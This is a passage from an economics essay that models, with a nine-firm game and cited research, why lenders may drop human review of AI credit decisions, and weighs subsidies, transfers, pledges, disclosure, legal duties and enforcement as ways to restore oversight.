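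The researchers then removed the subsidy and had the same groups play another 20 rounds. Most groups that faced random losses kept protection high. In groups where players lost the average amount for certain, protection declined, perhaps because the subsidy had displaced players' other reasons for choosing it. Human review mostly guards against occasional errors, so random losses are the closer comparison. The result is more encouraging than that of the effort experiment by van Huyck and colleagues, in which students abandoned high effort soon after it stopped being free. But Gong and colleagues subsidised players from the start, so they did not test whether a subsidy can move a group that has already settled on the worse equilibrium.

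### Support that nobody collects

Payments that depend on what rivals do can cost even less. Alvarez, Buera and Trachter (2026), in *Technology Adoption and Optimal Policy*, model firms that pay a fixed cost to adopt new technology and, by adopting, raise demand for one another's products. Two permanent subsidies correct the ordinary distortions in the model, but if complementarity is strong, the economy can remain stuck without adoption even with both in place, because each firm expects the others not to adopt.

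One remedy is for the government to promise an extra adoption subsidy that applies only if adoption is low and households consume more than they would on the efficient path, a sign that the economy is investing too little. Firms would adopt if the subsidy applied, so the pessimistic path is no longer an equilibrium. The economy then follows the efficient path, where the government never has to pay the extra subsidy. The government can withdraw the promise once adoption is high enough to continue by itself.

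A guarantee could do the same for oversight. Suppose a fund promises each firm with reviewers slightly more than it loses by not automating, which is *n* − 3 when it has *n* automated rivals. Keeping oversight is then every firm's best choice, whatever the others do:

| Firms with reviewers | Payment to each (just over) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
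| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 or more | 0 | Close to 0 |

The fund never needs much more than 9 in a year, and it pays nothing if all nine firms believe the promise and act on it together. It would also suit an industry that still has its reviewers, because it would insure each firm against being left behind. Its weakness is that the guarantee will not stop firms from automating if they suspect that the fund would stop paying after a wave of automation, when they would need it most.

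### A transfer from automated firms to the rest

Banerjee and Wang propose a scheme that needs no public money. In their regional model, the wages a firm pays its human team support other firms' sales, but the firm's own profit does not include this benefit. In the worked example, with outside owners and fixed wages, one more team raises other firms' sales by 35% of its payroll. Between 50 and 80 cents of each dollar of sales stays with local workers and the firms' owners. The benefit the firm ignores is therefore worth 17.5% to 28% of a team's payroll, depending on how many other firms have teams.

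They set a payment *s* equal to this benefit. If a share *x* of firms have teams, each automated firm pays *xs* and each firm with a team receives (1 − *x*)*s*. The payments sum to zero, and the scheme raises a firm's gain from switching from AI to a team by *s*. Once every firm has a team, the transfers stop because no automated firms are left to pay them.

For the nine firms, an equivalent rule is that each automated firm pays 0.63 a year to each firm with reviewers:

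| Firms with reviewers | Each automated firm pays | Each firm with reviewers receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 5.04 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 3.78 |
| 6 | 3.78 | 1.89 |
| 8 | 5.04 | 0.63 |
| 9 | No such firms | 0 |

A firm that restores oversight gains 5.04 in payments received and payments avoided, whatever its rivals do. This is slightly more than the most it could lose, so the rule removes the automated equilibrium. A charge above 5 would also remove it, but under this rule the money stays in the industry. Every automated firm in the table still makes a profit after paying.

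Governments already run schemes of this type for electric cars. California and China require carmakers to earn credits by selling electric vehicles or to buy credits from competitors with a surplus. According to Banerjee and Wang, Chinese carmakers paid one another 10.9 billion yuan for credits in 2021, and Tesla sold $6.5 billion of credits to other carmakers under such schemes from 2023 to 2025. Inspectors can count electric cars more easily than they can judge whether a credit officer really reviews loans.

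If the government wants only to bring the teams back, it can use a smaller temporary payment. In the worked example, a firm that rebuilds its team alone loses 5.5% of a full payroll. If firms look only at current profits, the payment must be at least that large to start a recovery, and the government can stop paying once 52% of firms have teams. If firms look ahead and can switch for free, it would have to keep paying until about 94% have teams. Above that share, pessimism alone can no longer restart automation.

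### When rebuilding costs too much

Banerjee and Wang also ask when recovery is worth its cost. They imagine a planner who maximises the combined surplus of the region's workers and firm owners, and can direct firms whenever they have a chance to reorganise. Whenever both equilibria exist, this surplus is higher with teams everywhere. But a region that has lost its teams must pay to recruit and train new ones, and the benefits arrive gradually.

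The planner's best plan is either to rebuild at every opportunity, to automate at every opportunity, or to keep exactly the teams that remain. Rebuilding is best when many teams have survived. Each team adds more to the region's surplus when others are already there, so the first teams to return add the least. Rebuilding can still be worthwhile when the next team would reduce the current surplus, because that team makes later ones more valuable.

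In the worked example, the decision depends on the cost of rebuilding one team:

| Cost, in years of a full team's payroll | When rebuilding is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Up to 2.1 | Always |
| 2.5 | If at least 31% of firms still have teams |
| 3 | If at least 74% of firms still have teams |
| Above 3.3 | Never |

Below these shares, the planner keeps the teams that remain but does not add to them. Hiring and training alone would rarely cost two years' payroll, so recovery is usually worthwhile in this example. Costs could be much higher if the skill had disappeared and new officers had nobody to learn from. The calculation also omits the harm that bad decisions do to borrowers, which could justify rebuilding oversight at a higher cost.

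Alvarez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their model. If households strongly dislike changes in consumption over time, an economy that starts with little adoption should remain there, even though high adoption would eventually let it consume more. Moving to a better equilibrium may therefore not be worthwhile. Preventing the loss of review teams avoids this problem, which is a reason to act while most firms still have them.

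### Agreements among rivals

Firms might restore oversight without payments if each could pledge to return to it only when enough others did the same. In the nine-firm game, the pledge should take effect once six firms have signed, because if six return together, the other three will follow. A firm loses nothing by signing early, since the pledge doesn't bind it until then. If the pledge took effect at five signatures, each signatory would have four automated rivals and gain 1 by breaking the pledge.

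Competition law makes such pledges risky. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The case concerns the pace of AI development rather than a bank's use of credit officers, but the subscribers are challenging the kind of public statement that a conditional pledge would require, in which a company says it would hold back if its competitors did.

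Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on exemptions. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The nine-firm game helps explain their caution. By restoring oversight together, the firms raise their combined profit by 63 a year, but the payoff table does not show where that money comes from. It might come from fewer bad loans, or from borrowers paying more because slower decisions weaken competition. Joint use of pricing software seems to have similarly weakened competition and raised prices at German petrol stations. An exemption based on the firms' profits alone would permit both kinds of gain,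 so a court or regulator would need evidence on prices, delays and errors to tell them apart.

Firms can reduce the legal risk by asking the government to set the rule. American law generally protects competitors who jointly petition for legislation, even if the law they want would limit competition. A supervisor could also collect each bank's pledge in confidence and announce only that enough had signed, so the banks never negotiate with one another.

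### Publishing what rivals do

Disclosure costs little, but its effect depends on what firms already believe about how many others have automated. Suppose two of the nine firms have automated and the other seven each think that four have. Those seven expect to gain 1 by automating but would actually lose 1, so publishing the true number would keep their reviewers in place. If firms instead underestimate how many have automated, publishing the true number can lead the rest to automate.

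Firms in the Italian and European surveys underestimated their peers' adoption. Those surveys did not cover human review, so lenders could instead overestimate how many of their peers do without it. A regulator could check this with a confidential survey before deciding whether to publish the number. Keeping it secret may not work for long, since companies that sell AI systems have an incentive to advertise how many banks use them.

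It may be safer to publish other facts, such as losses on reviewed and unreviewed loans, which would help lenders judge AI by its results instead of its popularity. Publishing these losses could still speed up automation if the unreviewed loans did better, but then lenders would at least have a good reason to automate.

### Legal duties

A law that requires human oversight changes both payoffs and expectations. If a lender expects its rivals to obey, it would lose 3 by automating alone, so it has no reason to break the law, even if nobody inspects it. If it expects them all to ignore the law, it complies only if the expected penalty exceeds 5. With a 20% chance of detection each year, the fine would have to be more than 25.

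The AI Act's oversight duty does not yet bind lenders, because its start date for uses such as credit scoring was postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 14 covers how suppliers design their systems, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A lender that can reorganise only every few years already has some reason to keep its loan officers, because it can expect rivals to need theirs once the duty applies, but each postponement weakens that reason.

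Enforcement is hardest when everyone is breaking the law. Suppose a supervisor can punish only one bank a year. If all nine have automated and it picks one at random, each faces a one-in-nine chance of a fine, so the fine must exceed 45 to make a bank restore oversight while the others stay automated. If the supervisor instead publishes a list and always fines the first automated bank on it, a fine of just over 5 is enough. The first bank restores oversight because its punishment would be certain. The second bank then faces certain punishment and does the same, and so on down the list. The threat to dismiss the most senior worker in Tenev's model works the same way. Banks would probably challenge the list as unfair, although a supervisor that complied with the law itself might defend it as a way to set priorities.

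### Reviewers who approve everything

All these policies reward or require human oversight, so a firm can profit by faking it. Suppose six of the nine firms accept payments to restore review, but three of them hire officers who approve whatever the AI recommends. Each of the three unpaid firms still has five automated rivals, so it stays automated. The regulator has paid enough firms to form a tipping set, but the three that really restored review are too few to tip the others.

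Firms could satisfy rules that count reviewers or overrides without providing real oversight. They could employ reviewers who have no time to read files, or reverse harmless decisions to meet an override target. Payments could instead depend on how many planted errors reviewers catch and whether they can stop a decision before it takes effect. These tests add to the cost of every policy described here, and firms will try to recognise the planted cases.

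### Thresholds that the regulator does not know

The ranked payments also depend on the regulator knowing how strongly firms affect one another. Suppose it believes that each firm's return reduces the others' gain from automating by 1, but the true effect is only 0.5. The first firm accepts its offer of just over 5. The second would still lose 4.5 by returning, so it refuses its offer of just over 4. The regulator then pays just over 5 a year to keep reviewers at one firm, and no other firm returns.

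The regulator could ask firms how much compensation they need, but each would have reason to exaggerate. It could also start with small offers and raise them until firms accept, though firms that expected this would wait. A rule that covers each firm's loss whatever its rivals do is less sensitive to mistakes about how firms affect one another, but it still requires a reliable estimate of that loss. Protecting an existing oversight equilibrium takes less knowledge, because the regulator only has to keep automation well below the lowest plausible threshold.

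### Rivals abroad

A national regulator cannot pay, charge or inspect firms abroad. If two of the nine firms are abroad and automate whatever the others do, the seven domestic firms can still stay at the equilibrium with oversight, since each would lose 1 by automating. With three such firms abroad, the domestic firms are indifferent between automating and keeping oversight. With four, each of the five domestic firms gains 1 by automating even if the other domestic firms keep oversight. Temporary support would then fail, and the regulator would have to pay the five firms just over 5 a year in total for as long as it wanted them to keep their reviewers.

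Climate policy faces the same difficulty, because industry may move to countries outside an agreement. Heal and Kunreuther (2011), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, argue that this threat shrinks as more countries join, and that members can add to the pressure to join by taxing imports from countries that stay out. They also point to the Montreal Protocol, under which poor countries received payments to cover the cost of replacing chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

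For lending, the closest equivalent to a border tax is to apply the oversight rule to anyone who lends to domestic borrowers, wherever the lender is based. The AI Act partly takes this approach, since it covers foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output. Such rules work less well for firms that compete abroad. A European bank lending in Asia would still face automated rivals there.

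### When oversight is the worse state

These policies are justified only if an industry with reviewers is better than one without them. AI may make fewer mistakes than tired officers, treat similar applicants more alike, and give an answer the same day. If so, the industry may be stuck with too little automation. In the version of the nine-firm game with 2*n* added to both payoffs, each firm earns 19 when all automate and 10 when all keep oversight, but a firm that automates alone still loses 3, so no firm automates first. Payments of just over 3, 2 and 1 to three firms, and a token sum to a fourth, would move the whole industry to automation, while the subsidy for oversight would keep it in the worse state.

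Alvarez and colleagues describe a related possibility, which they call an abundance trap. Firms maintain a costly technology because others do, even though households would be better off if the firms sold it and stopped investing. This can happen when people are impatient and willing to let consumption vary over time. Review departments could be a similar burden if their officers would produce more in other jobs.

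The American navy's early support for light-water nuclear reactors helped make them the standard design, although later evidence favoured two alternatives known at the time. Heijmans cites this case and argues that large subsidies can themselves cause firms to coordinate on the wrong outcome when a planner must set them before learning which outcome is better. He therefore prefers partial subsidies that leave firms free to respond to new information.

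Better evidence on lending is hard to get, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A lender could have officers and AI judge the same random sample of applications, and grant some loans that either of them would refuse. The test needs competent officers, which a fully automated industry may no longer have. In the nine-firm game, keeping three firms with reviewers while the other six automated would cost the regulator just over 9 a year. The regulator would have to go on paying, since a divided industry doesn't last on its own, but the industry could still compare officers with AI and would still have people who could train others if the AI turned out to be worse.
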